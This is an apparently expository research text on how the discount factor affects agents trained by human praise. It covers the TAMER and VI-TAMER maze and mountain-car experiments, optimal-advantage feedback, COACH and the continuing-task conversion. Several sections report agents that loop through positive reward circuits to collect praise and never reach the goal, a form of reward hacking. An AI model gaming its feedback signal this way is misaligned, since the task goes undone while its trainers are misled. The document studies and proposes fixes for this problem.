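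Over the last 500 episodes, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Average performance was best at low values of γ and fell as γ rose.

With all 19 models, the car collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of them, it collected more at every value of γ that led to complete failure than at any value that did not. The other three broke this pattern by 15% or less. The program therefore came closer to its learning objective as γ rose, and its task performance collapsed because of this, not because it failed to learn.

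Knox and Stone watched the cars that had learned from five of the models at γ = 1, and each car repeated roughly the same circuit until the episode ended. At γ = 1 the cars performed well at first, for longer with some models than with others, and then quickly dropped to the worst possible result. A designer who tried a high γ for a few hundred episodes might not have noticed the problem.

The exact shape of the decline between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is uncertain, because a different learning program might have found policies with higher returns at the intermediate values. The results at the two ends are more reliable. At γ = 0, the program only has to learn Ĥ itself. At γ = 1, any loop with a positive total that the car can repeat forever has an infinite return, so no policy can beat it.

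The more serious weakness is that all 19 people had taught agents with γ = 0 and had presumably learned to praise them accordingly. Someone who watched a car with γ = 1 roll around in the valley would probably start to punish it, but a frozen model doesn't include that change in behavior. The experiment therefore shows that praise meant for a fully myopic agent is unsuitable for one that looks far ahead, but not that people are unable to teach a far-sighted agent.

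The frozen models also have the advantage of giving the same praise at every γ, so the trainers cannot explain why one car climbs the hill and another circles below it. With live trainers, changing γ changes the agent's behavior, which changes the rewards that people give, and these effects are hard to separate afterward.

### Forty-two live trainers

Knox and Stone ran the second experiment in the small maze. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned each an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. This time the trainers reacted to an agent that actually used the γ being tested. Before the session that counted, the trainers watched a video, steered the robot themselves and held a practice session.

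Knox and Stone had 42 trainers left after removing people who had mistyped a code, had incomplete logs or had given almost no feedback. The agents used VI-TAMER and knew the layout of the maze, so they could work out a nearly optimal plan within a few steps of any change in Ĥ. If an agent avoided the goal, poor planning was probably not the cause.

A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or had taken 300 steps. Five perfect runs take 95 steps, so the trainers had some room for error. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test to compare how many agents in each group reached the goal all five times. The test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if γ had no effect. The numbers of successful agents below follow from the published p-values and group sizes.

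| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal five times | p-value, compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no count published | no test published |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

Success declined as γ rose, and the difference between the lowest and highest values is far too large to be due to chance. The groups at γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 differ by only one agent, so the experiment is good evidence for a low γ but not for 0 in particular. In 2012, Knox and Stone expected γ = 0 to work best in episodic tasks with a goal, but in the later article they expected low values in general to work best in such tasks.

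The balance of praise and punishment suggests that positive circuits kept agents from reaching the goal. The agents that never reached it received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward, although we would normally expect failing agents to receive less praise than successful ones. At each γ, Knox and Stone found a threshold ratio above which no agent reached the goal and below which every agent reached it at least once. This threshold fell as γ rose, so agents that looked further ahead failed at lower ratios of praise to punishment.

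Trainers partly adjusted their balance of positive and negative reward to the discount factor, γ. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more positive than negative reward. At γ = 0.7, five of eight did so, two gave more negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more negative than positive reward, which no earlier study had reported. The correlation between γ and the ratio of positive to negative reward was −0.54 across all 42 trainers and −0.76 among those whose agents reached the goal at least once.

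Knox and Stone offer two explanations for the stronger correlation among successful trainers. A high γ may exclude trainers who praise generously, because their agents never reach the goal. It may also make trainers harsher when they see that praise has little effect. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Both processes probably occurred, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

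Because the maze has only 30 states, every reward model could be checked for positive circuits after training. Of the 42 models, 35 (83.3%) had at least one. (An early preview of the results in the 2015 article gives 86.6%, but both papers give the count as 35.) Even among trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half had created a positive circuit. All seven models without one came from trainers whose ratio of praise to punishment was below 0.63.

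None of those seven models came from the group with γ = 0. All ten trainers in that group had created positive circuits, yet their agents all reached the goal every time. With γ = 1, the same rewards would have kept an agent from ever finishing. Someone who has trained a TAMER agent successfully therefore cannot assume that raising γ afterward will improve it.

The experiment was small, with one maze and seven to ten people at each value of γ. Eight people dropped out of the analysis, six of them from the groups at 0.99 and 1, so the comparison at high values of γ rests on the fewest trainers. The sessions were also short, and with more practice some people might have learned to manage a far-sighted agent. Knox and Stone caution that other instructions, key values or learning programs could change the outcome. Still, the two experiments agree on the main point despite having different weaknesses.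 The stored models cannot adapt to the agent, but the live trainers could, and they still mostly failed at high values of γ.

### Giving only negative reward

An obvious fix is to make every reward negative, as with the coded reward of −1 per step. No loop can then have a positive total, and the agent has a reason to reach the goal, because the punishment stops there. The designer could let the trainer give only degrees of punishment, or subtract a fixed amount from every reward.

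Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every terminal state is a goal. Suppose the corridor has a pit to the left of square 1, and falling in also ends the task. Subtracting 2 from both of the mild trainer's rewards, +1 and −0.5, makes a forward step worth −1 and a backward step worth −2.5. At γ = 1, walking from square 1 to the goal totals −4, while stepping into the pit gives −2.5. The agent therefore steps into the pit, even though its trainer rated every step toward the goal above every step away from it. Knox and Stone later added such a pit to their maze.

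A smaller subtraction would work in this corridor. At γ = 1, subtracting more than 0.25 makes the loops unprofitable, and subtracting less than 1.5 keeps the goal more attractive than the pit. But these limits depend on how generous the trainer is and how far away the goal and the pit are, which the designer doesn't know before training starts. With a less consistent trainer, there may be no amount that satisfies both conditions.

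Knox and Stone also object to using only negative reward because they think the trainer should decide which endings are good. When all reward is negative, any ending benefits the agent by stopping further negative reward, so the trainer has to punish the route to a bad ending enough to outweigh that benefit. Knox and Stone wanted a method that a person could use for any task, including one in which the agent should avoid a terminal state for as long as possible.

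Another option is to give the agent a steady reward after it has finished. In the corridor with the mild trainer and γ = 0.99, about 0.24 per step would make finishing worthwhile, since the loop averages 0.25. Knox and Stone consider this more biologically natural, because an animal that finishes one activity is free to gain from the next. They did not test a fixed amount. The amount would again have to suit the trainer, and the agent would also receive it after ending in a pit unless the designer had marked the pit as a failure in advance. Knox and Stone preferred to make the task continuing, which in effect sets the value of finishing from the trainer's own rewards.

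A time limit doesn't solve the problem either, as Ho and colleagues note. An agent with six steps to cross the corridor earns 4 points at γ = 1 by walking straight to the goal. If it adds one round trip on the way, it earns 4.5 and still arrives in time. The trainer can remove the gain from looping by praising intermediate steps less or punishing wrong ones more, but either change requires calculating totals around loops the trainer may not have thought of.

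### Checking a reward model for circuits

A designer who wants to use a γ above 0 can look for positive circuits in Ĥ before trusting it. In a task with a limited number of states and predictable moves, there is an exact test, a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm from graph theory:

1. Give every state a value of 0, and leave the terminal states at 0 throughout.
2. For each state, find the action with the highest sum of Ĥ and the value of the next state. If this sum is higher than the state's current value, replace the value with it.
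3. Repeat step 2 for as many sweeps as there are states. If any value still rises in one further sweep, Ĥ contains a positive circuit.

The test works because, if no circuit has a positive total reward, revisiting a state never increases the total, so the most rewarding route has fewer steps than there are states. With the tidy trainer's rewards of +1 and −1, the values of squares 1 to 4 settle at 4, 3, 2 and 1, but with +1 and −0.5 they never settle. For the maze, 31 sweeps are enough, and VI-TAMER does more than that in a single step.

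A circuit that passes this test is certain to be a problem only at γ = 1. At a lower γ the agent may still prefer the goal, as it does in the corridor at 0.7. To check whether it does, the designer can calculate the best policy for the agent's γ and follow it from the starting state. If moves are predictable and the policy returns to a state already visited, the agent will repeat that loop forever. Ho and colleagues used this method to find loops in the rewards of 38 of their 39 trainers, and repeated it over a range of discount factors.

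If moves are partly random, the agent may not be able to repeat a loop exactly, so Knox and colleagues replace the best loop with the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain in the long run. If a policy can go on indefinitely with a positive average, the agent has a reason never to finish when γ = 1. In mountain car, position and speed vary continuously, so the car never returns to precisely the same state. The designer can instead let an agent practice on the frozen model at several values of γ, as Knox and Stone did. The warning sign is that predicted praise rises while the agent takes longer to finish.

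The test has to cover actions that the trainer has never judged. In the maze experiment, Ĥ started at 0 everywhere, and a step without feedback counted as a reward of 0. A trainer who praised forward steps and ignored backward ones would therefore have produced a positive circuit without ever praising a mistake. The designer should also repeat the test throughout training, because Ĥ changes with every key press and a model that passes early in a session can fail a minute later.

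## Deciding whether praise is a reward or a verdict on long-run quality

An agent has a reason to repeat a positive circuit only if it treats key presses as rewards to accumulate. Knox and Stone designed TAMER on the assumption that each press is instead the trainer's judgment of a step's long-run quality. If so, the agent has no need to add the presses up, and γ = 0 is correct even in a task without loops.

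If praise is a reward worth having for its own sake, an agent with γ = 0 ignores future praise, which is most of what it should consider. The designer therefore has to decide whether people mean their praise as a reward of this kind or as a verdict on long-run quality.

### Praise as optimal advantage

Suppose the trainer in the corridor wants the agent to reach square 5 quickly, and so thinks of each step as losing 1 point. At γ = 1, an agent on square 3 loses 2 points by walking straight to the goal. If it steps left first, it loses 4 points, 1 for that step and 3 for the walk from square 2. The optimal advantage is therefore 0 for going right and −2 for going left. The advantages are the same on squares 2 and 4.

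If the trainer sends exactly these numbers as human reward, a fully myopic agent takes the action with the highest number and goes right. Greedy choice is enough in any task where the reward equals the optimal advantage, because the best action in a state always has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage.

An agent that adds up these numbers also behaves correctly, as Knox and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper on optimal advantage. Since no reward is above 0, no sequence of actions can total more than 0. Since every state offers an action worth exactly 0, the agent can always reach that total. The best value of every state is therefore 0, and with A* for the optimal advantage,

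Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The discount factor has dropped out, so the best policy is the same at every γ. In the corridor at γ = 1, finishing is worth 0 and each round trip subtracts 2 from the total.

Planning ahead is then harmless but unnecessary. Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 random grid worlds. It learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the task's own reward, because the immediate reward already contained all the information needed to choose well. It still had to learn from experience that every state was worth 0, when it could have chosen the action with the highest immediate reward from the start.

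### The constant behind the corridor's loop

The milder trainer, who gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, is sending the optimal advantage in disguise:

0.75 × 0 + 1 = 1

0.75 × (−2) + 1 = −0.5

The factor of 0.75 is harmless at any γ because it scales all returns equally. The added 1 creates the circuit. When an agent returns to its starting square at γ = 1, the state values cancel, so the optimal advantages add up to the task's own reward for the trip. For two steps this is −2, or −1.5 after scaling. Adding 1 to each step raises the total to +0.5. With a constant below 0.75, the round trip would still lose points.

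Adding 1 to every reward does not change a fully myopic agent's choice, because the agent compares 1 with −0.5 instead of 0 with −1.5, and the first option is still better. Its choices would stay the same even if the added constant differed from state to state, as when a trainer becomes more generous near the goal.

Trainers have a good reason to add a constant to their feedback. Optimal advantage is 0 for a perfect step and negative for any other, so a trainer who followed it exactly would press "bad" after mistakes and never press "good". Most people would rather confirm a good step by pressing "good". This would explain why trainers praise so much even when an agent performs badly.

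Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish several meanings that a trainer's number could have. It could be the task's own reward for the step, or simply 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, or an advantage. In the corridor, these meanings have quite different consequences:

| Meaning of the number | Right | Left | Agent with γ = 0 | Agent with a higher γ |
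|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the step | −1 | −1 | gets no guidance | reaches the goal |
| Correct or wrong | 1 | 0 | reaches the goal | avoids the goal above about 0.62 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 | reaches the goal | reaches the goal |
| Optimal advantage × 0.75, plus 1 | 1 | −0.5 | reaches the goal | avoids the goal above about 0.82 |

Shah and colleagues argue that an agent can safely add up signals of 1 and 0, because a single wrong action loses one of the 1s. Their argument assumes that the 1s never end. In the corridor they end at the goal, so when γ is above about 0.62, the agent earns more by stepping back and forth than by going straight to the goal.

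The table also shows that γ = 0 is a mistake when the trainer only reports the penalty for each step, because a fully myopic agent then assigns the same value to both directions.

### Using a learned verdict as a reward

Knox and colleagues studied what happens when a program wrongly treats a verdict on long-run quality as a reward. Most programs that learn scores from a judge's choices between two clips are built on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more total reward, called its partial return. Knox and colleagues think it more likely that people prefer the clip with less regret, the one that departs less from the best possible behavior. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages.

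The difference is easy to see in the corridor. One clip starts on square 3 and goes right twice, and another starts there and goes left twice. Each contains two steps at a cost of 1, so the partial returns are both −2. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. Both theories use the same formula for the probability that a judge prefers clip 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of clip 1 − score of clip 2))

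A judge that uses partial return is equally likely to choose either clip. If it uses regret instead, it chooses the walk to the goal about 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what a person would do.

The program fits its scores the same way under either theory. If people judge by regret, the scores approximate the optimal advantage, even if the designer thinks they are rewards and has an agent add them up. If the scores were exact, adding them up would not change which actions are best. But the comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and the scores contain errors, so the best action in a state may score 0.3 or −0.2 instead of 0.

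To check that this was the only source of trouble, Knox and colleagues subtracted the highest score in each state from every score in that state. In 90 small grid worlds, an agent that added up the corrected scores performed the same as one that chose greedily. They advise against this correction in practice because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return. A designer who is sure that the scores are advantages can choose greedily instead.

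They prefer a gentler remedy, which is to let clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. The judge's choices then involve steps whose value the program knows, and this ties the scale to zero. In 30 grid worlds with three-step clips, the highest scores moved much closer to 0, though not all the way. The agent that added up scores improved a great deal, while the greedy agent hardly changed. (One figure caption has the two agents the other way round, but the main text and the theory support this version.)

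A greedy agent goes wrong only if an error changes which action scores highest in a state. An agent that adds up scores at γ = 1 accumulates errors around a loop, and the sign of the total determines whether it ever finishes, as we saw in the previous section's 90 grid worlds.

How much error such an agent can tolerate depends on the task. In the corridor, the true advantages of a round trip add up to −2, so the errors would have to average more than +1 per step to make it attractive. In a task that should go on forever, the best loop consists entirely of optimal actions and its advantages add up to 0, so if the errors push the total of every loop even slightly below 0, the agent has a reason to end the task.

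These experiments used simulated judges designed to follow the regret theory, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret, but not whether people actually judge that way.

### What people's comparisons reflect

Knox and others (2022) found that regret describes a set of real human choices better than partial return does. But people don't seem to be committed to either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people toward one or the other. Their subjects compared clips of a vehicle that lost 1 point per move, gained 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. A clip full of coins can have the higher partial return while a clip that heads for the destination has the lower regret.

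When the researchers displayed the relevant totals next to the clips, people's choices closely followed whichever measure they saw. Training people in one of the measures also shifted their choices toward it. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, significant only for some measures in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, its effect disappeared for one of the measures, possibly because they were tired.

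A designer who plans to use γ = 0 can therefore ask people for a verdict ("Was this the best thing to do here?") rather than a reward ("How much did this step gain?"). The results come from comparisons of clips, so we can only guess how wording affects live key presses. Because the effect of wording was weak, the designer should probably also train people and then check their feedback.

A smaller study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) is compatible with the view that praise is a verdict on long-run quality, but cannot establish it. Eight people rated clips of behavior and often gave different ratings to clips with similar task reward. They may have considered where the behavior was leading, but they may also have cared about style or rated inconsistently.

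### Praise as communication

The garden-path experiments with cartoon dogs, in which nearly everyone created a positive circuit, tested what teachers mean by their feedback. Ho and colleagues compared a reward-maximizing learner, which tries to collect as much feedback as possible over time, with an action-signaling learner, which treats each response as evidence of whether the action was correct. In their 2015 paper, they point out that the two make the same choices unless the reward-maximizing learner gives enough weight to future feedback. At γ = 0 their choices are the same, so a TAMER agent already treats praise as a comment on the action.

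Of the 39 teachers, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four words of praise to nothing at all. They evidently understood that such a sequence was attractive overall and still gave feedback that offered it, so the circuits were probably not an oversight. The kind of feedback didn't matter much. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half only verbal ones. In the physical group, 36 of the 40 people created circuits, as did 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

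The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learners actually responded to feedback. Each person trained one of six programs for ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. Four programs were reward-maximizing learners and two were action-signaling learners. The simpler action-signaling program started with equal probability on all 2,592 policies possible on the grid, and each piece of feedback raised the probability of the policies that agreed with it. In one experiment the learner appeared as a dog that sometimes acted at random, in another as a dog that never did, and in the last as a four-year-old boy named Alex who had to reach the bathroom without crossing the carpet.

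People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they were clearly more successful at teaching the action-signaling learners to complete the task. The reward-maximizing learners typically walked around on the path collecting praise. People generally had less success training the programs that were better at maximizing reward.

Simulated teachers taught all six reward-maximizing programs within the ten days by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing wrong turns. The human teachers didn't do this. They praised reward-maximizing programs for intermediate steps about as much as the other programs, and in the first experiment they gave the most praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were best at exploiting it.

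This partly conflicts with the live maze experiment, where trainers of agents with a high γ gave more punishment than praise. The maze sessions lasted up to 300 steps and the dog sessions at most 100, so the maze trainers had more time to notice that praise was backfiring. In both experiments, most people did not find feedback that got a far-sighted agent to its goal.

People also seem to look for a message in the punishment they receive. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

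Setting γ = 0 can fail even when teachers use praise to communicate. The 16 teachers who praised any step onto a path tile were probably communicating too, perhaps that the dog should learn to stay on the path before it learned the direction. A dog with γ = 0 would learn to stay on the path but not which way to go, because a step toward the house and a step away from it would earn the same praise. For γ = 0 to work, the best action in each state has to receive more praise than the others, and a designer can check this.

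### The same step, praised or punished

Teachers also reduced their praise as a dog improved. When 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row, the average total for the six-step loop fell to +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline could come from boredom, or from a change in what counts as good if teachers compare each action with what they have come to expect.

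*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route, and an "alright" dog avoided the green squares but took a detour. Each dog behaved this way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback each dog received for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

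| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step, its starting square and its consequences were identical in all three groups. Trainers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Fatigue cannot explain a change of sign, and all the trainers had watched the same number of rounds. The average of 9.8 is barely distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the "bad" group and each of the others is much more certain.

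These results rule out the simplest version of the verdict theory. Optimal advantage compares an action with the best policy, so it would have been the same for all three dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people compare the action with the agent's current policy instead. This is the ordinary advantage, Q minus V, where V is the value of following that policy.

Their theory fits the "bad" and "good" groups well but not the "alright" group. A dog that always takes the detour is following its policy when it takes it again, so its advantage is 0. People gave it an average of −18.3, the lowest of the three groups. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving, or they may have judged it partly against the best route. Human feedback probably combines both standards. *SP3O* (2026) uses the current policy as its standard for learning from comparisons, on the grounds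 that judges then need to understand only how that policy behaves, not what the best one would do.

### Changing the policy without a reward model

If feedback is an advantage over the current policy, an agent can use it without predicting it. MacGlashan and colleagues do this in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). A COACH agent has a policy that gives each action a probability, and a set of adjustable numbers, θ, determines these probabilities. After an action a in state s and feedback f, the agent computes

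new θ = θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and α again sets the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent taking, and therefore updating, more probable actions more often.

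Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), otherwise left. At θ = 0, it chooses each direction half the time. It goes right and receives +1. The fraction in the rule then equals the probability of going left, 0.5, so with α = 0.1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability of going right rises to about 51.2%. A reward of −1 for going left would have the same effect.

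COACH takes its rule from actor-critic methods, a standard family of algorithms. One part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates the advantage, which is whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH the trainer does the critic's job. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change can improve. To give such feedback, the trainer has to infer the agent's policy from its behavior.

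The advantage shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose going right is worth 2 points more than going left in the long run:

| Probability of going right | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

A trainer who follows this table praises generously at first, then less, and finally not at all. A COACH agent keeps what it has learned when praise stops, because feedback of 0 changes nothing. In every row, the advantages also average 0 when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so later feedback adds nothing on average to an earlier action's credit as long as the policy stays the same.

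The update rule contains no γ, so the designer has no horizon to set, and the trainer's judgment already reflects how much later consequences matter. This becomes a weakness if the trainer sends something other than an advantage. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go right for an immediate 10 points or left for 4 points followed by 10 more. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the trainer reports the points, the original COACH, which passes feedback back to earlier actions, behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left. Shah and colleagues correct this by multiplying the update at step t by γ raised to the power t, and they prove that their version converges when the feedback is the task's own reward, a signal of correct or wrong, or an advantage.

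### Why a stored reward model goes out of date

If the feedback for an action depends on what the agent usually does, Ĥ has no fixed number to predict and mixes judgments from different stages of training. Setting γ to 0 doesn't solve this problem, because the agent still chooses greedily by comparing predictions it may have learned at different times.

Suppose someone trains a TAMER agent on the dog's task. While the agent is still crossing the green squares, the trainer praises the detour, and the detour's predicted reward rises to 0.6. The agent then finds the shortest route, and enthusiastic praise raises that route's predicted reward to 0.8. Once the short route is routine, the trainer gives it only +0.2 each time. With α = 0.1, its predicted reward falls to 0.74, 0.69, 0.64 and then 0.59. That is below the detour's 0.6, so the agent goes back to the detour, even though all four rewards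 were positive.

A trainer still watching can correct the agent by punishing the detour, which is easier because TAMER gives more weight to recent feedback. If the trainer leaves before doing so, the agent keeps the mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot. In simulations by Shah and colleagues on a grid of 100 squares, TAMER also had difficulty with advantage feedback, although they note that it did well with such feedback in other experiments.

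The outdated predictions do more damage at a higher γ. They distort the ranking of actions within a state, and they also enter the sums for every route that passes through that state. If the trainer praised generously early on, the model can retain a positive circuit long after the trainer has stopped approving of the steps in it.

Recent work pays more attention to the moving standard. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. *Pref-GUIDE* examines feedback from 50 people, who each gave 5 to 10 minutes of feedback on each of three video games. In the two games that required exploration, the same person often gave very different scores to clips that an image-recognition program rated as similar. *Pref-GUIDE* attributes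 this to rising expectations, but inattention or differences that the program missed could also explain it.

Their remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave within the same five-second window, because the person's standard has little time to change. Ten scores in a window yield 45 comparisons, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. A general rise in expectations cancels out because it lowers all the scores in the window together. But the method can learn a preference directly only if better and worse behavior occur in the same window, which happens less often as the agent improves.

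## Turning an episodic task into a continuing one

An agent that adds up future praise at γ = 0.99 may avoid the goal because praise no longer counts once the agent gets there. Setting γ to 0 solves this by making the agent ignore later praise. In 2013, Knox and Stone instead kept γ high and removed the end of the task, so that the agent could receive more praise after reaching the goal.

### From the goal back to the start

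In ordinary training, the program ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal and then puts it back at the start. The conversion leaves the training session as it is and changes only how the agent experiences the last step:

1. The agent takes the action that leads into the goal and receives human reward for it as usual.
2. The program reports the start state, not a terminal state, as the result of that action.
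3. The agent values the action as its reward plus γ times the value of the start state.

Knox and Stone remark that one can also regard the task as still episodic and the conversion as "tricking the agent".

In the corridor, the step forward from square 4 now leads to square 1 instead of the goal. With the mild trainer's rewards of +1 and −0.5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always goes forward gets +1 on every step forever, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any square. If it steps back once and then always goes forward, its return is −0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 98.5. Alternating forever between squares 3 and 4 still returns about 24.6, which is more than the return of 1 for finishing in the episodic task but less than the return for always going forward in the continuing one.

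| γ | Dodging forever | Finishing, episodic task | Always going forward, continuing task | One step back first, continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | 100 | 98.5 |

In the continuing corridor, a backward step lowers the return from that step by 1.5 at every γ below 1, because the agent gets −0.5 instead of +1 and the return available afterward is unchanged. At γ = 1, the returns from going forward forever and dodging forever can't be compared, because both are infinite.

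We can describe the same change while still letting the task end at the goal. The terminal state is then worth the return that the agent expects from the start, instead of 0, as in an ordinary episodic task. In the corridor, that return is 100, as if the agent received a steady reward of 1 per step after finishing. Knox and Stone point out that the two descriptions are equivalent as long as the agent's values are accurate for its policy.

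The conversion also works when the task has a bad ending. Subtracting 2 from the mild trainer's rewards made the agent step into the pit beside square 1 to stop the punishment. If the pit also returns the agent to square 1, the punishment continues. At γ = 0.99, walking forward forever is then worth −100, and stepping into the pit once before walking forward is worth −2.5 + 0.99 × (−100) = −101.5. The agent therefore walks to the goal without being told which ending is good.

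The agent can still follow positive circuits, but it can now also earn praise by completing the task again and again. When γ is close to 1, it chooses the behavior with the highest average reward per step. With the mild trainer, a lap of the corridor averages 1 per step, while a round trip between two squares averages only 0.25.

A trainer whose attention fades can still create a harmful circuit. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for the first step of a lap, 0.2 for each of the other three and nothing for backward steps. A lap then averages 0.4 per step, while pacing between squares 1 and 2 averages 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 50 for pacing and about 40 for walking laps, so the agent never reaches the goal. At γ = 0, the agent would reach the goal every time, because each forward step earns more than the backward step from the same square.

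### The VI-TAMER algorithm

Knox and Stone tested the conversion with VI-TAMER, the algorithm from their live maze experiment. It combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard method that computes the value of every state by repeated updates. It runs four processes in parallel:

1. The main process reads the current state, chooses an action and stores the pair of state and action with a label of 0. It then carries out the action and waits for the next time step.
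2. The feedback process waits for key presses. It divides each one among the recent actions by delay credit and adds the shares to their labels.
3. The modeling process takes stored pairs that are too old to receive further credit, uses them to update Ĥ and deletes them.
4. The planning process goes through all the states again and again and recalculates their values.

The planning process applies the Bellman update to each state s:

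new V(s) = the maximum over all actions a of [ Ĥ(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In the corridor, each move has only one possible result, so the sum is the value of the next square. To choose an action, the main process computes the bracketed expression for every action in the current state and takes the one with the highest result.

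Suppose Ĥ already matches the mild trainer's rewards, γ is 0.99 and all values start at 0. The planning process updates squares 1 to 4 in order, and each new value immediately replaces the old one. The first sweep gives 1, 1, 1 and 1.99. Square 4 gets more because it leads to square 1, whose value is already 1. The second sweep gives 1.99, 1.99, 2.97 and 2.97, and further sweeps bring all four values close to 100.

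In the maze, VI-TAMER made one sweep every 20 milliseconds, or 40 during each step. A change in Ĥ can spread at least one cell further with each sweep, so 40 sweeps are enough for it to reach all 30 cells before the next action. The values may take longer to settle at γ = 0.99, because 40 sweeps can leave about two thirds of an error (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). That matters little if the error is the same in every state, since it then doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

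Knox and Stone fixed the number of sweeps because VI-TAMER ran in the trainers' web browsers, where a faster computer would otherwise have produced a better planner. Assigning credit for delayed feedback was also simple at this speed, because a press applied only to the period from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds before it, which included at most two steps.

Unlike TAMER, VI-TAMER needs T, a model of how actions change the state, because at any γ above 0 the agent has to know where each action leads. T is easy to write down for a maze with four directions and fixed walls. A robot in someone's home would probably have to learn T from experience, and errors in T would distort the values as much as errors in Ĥ do.

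The conversion requires only a small change to T, making every move into the goal lead to the start. The conversion does not depend on VI-TAMER. A program that learns by trial and error can receive the start state as the next state after the goal.

### The maze without an end

Knox and Stone then repeated their live maze experiment with the continuing version of the task. They recruited 25 people for each of the same five values of γ, gave them the same instructions and keys, and had 107 left after the usual exclusions. Sessions now lasted until the robot had reached the goal ten times or taken 450 steps. To keep the results comparable, they counted only the first five arrivals within 300 steps.

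They published most of the success rates as a chart. Their later tests of the successful agents give exact numbers for three of the groups, shown here beside the episodic results:

| γ | Trainers, continuing task | Agents that reached the goal five times, continuing task | Agents that reached the goal five times, episodic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no count published | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 21 | no count published | 7 of 8 |
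| 0.9 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 5 of 10 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 (83%) | no count published |
| 1 | 23 | 12 (52%) | 1 of 7 |

The success rate no longer fell steadily as γ rose. It was highest at γ = 0.99, and all groups with γ below 1 did similarly well. The only notable difference was between the groups at 0.99 and 1, and it fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.0574). Knox and Stone had expected poor results at γ = 1 and included it only for comparison. Designers generally avoid that value in continuing tasks because near-term rewards become insignificant within an infinite sum.

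An experiment with groups of about 20 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so this one does not show that all values of γ below 1 work equally well. It does show that a far-sighted agent can learn from ordinary trainers, which Knox and Stone describe as the first success of its kind. The controller of the simulated arm also used γ = 0.99 but looked only about half a second ahead.

Success rates can differ noticeably between the two experiments even when the agent is the same, which limits how far we can trust comparisons between them. The fully myopic agents behave the same in both versions of the task, yet their success rate was lower in the continuing experiment than in the episodic one, where it was 10 out of 10. The difference was not significant (p = 0.2890), and Knox and Stone attribute it either to chance or to a less able group of trainers, since the experiments took place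 at different times.

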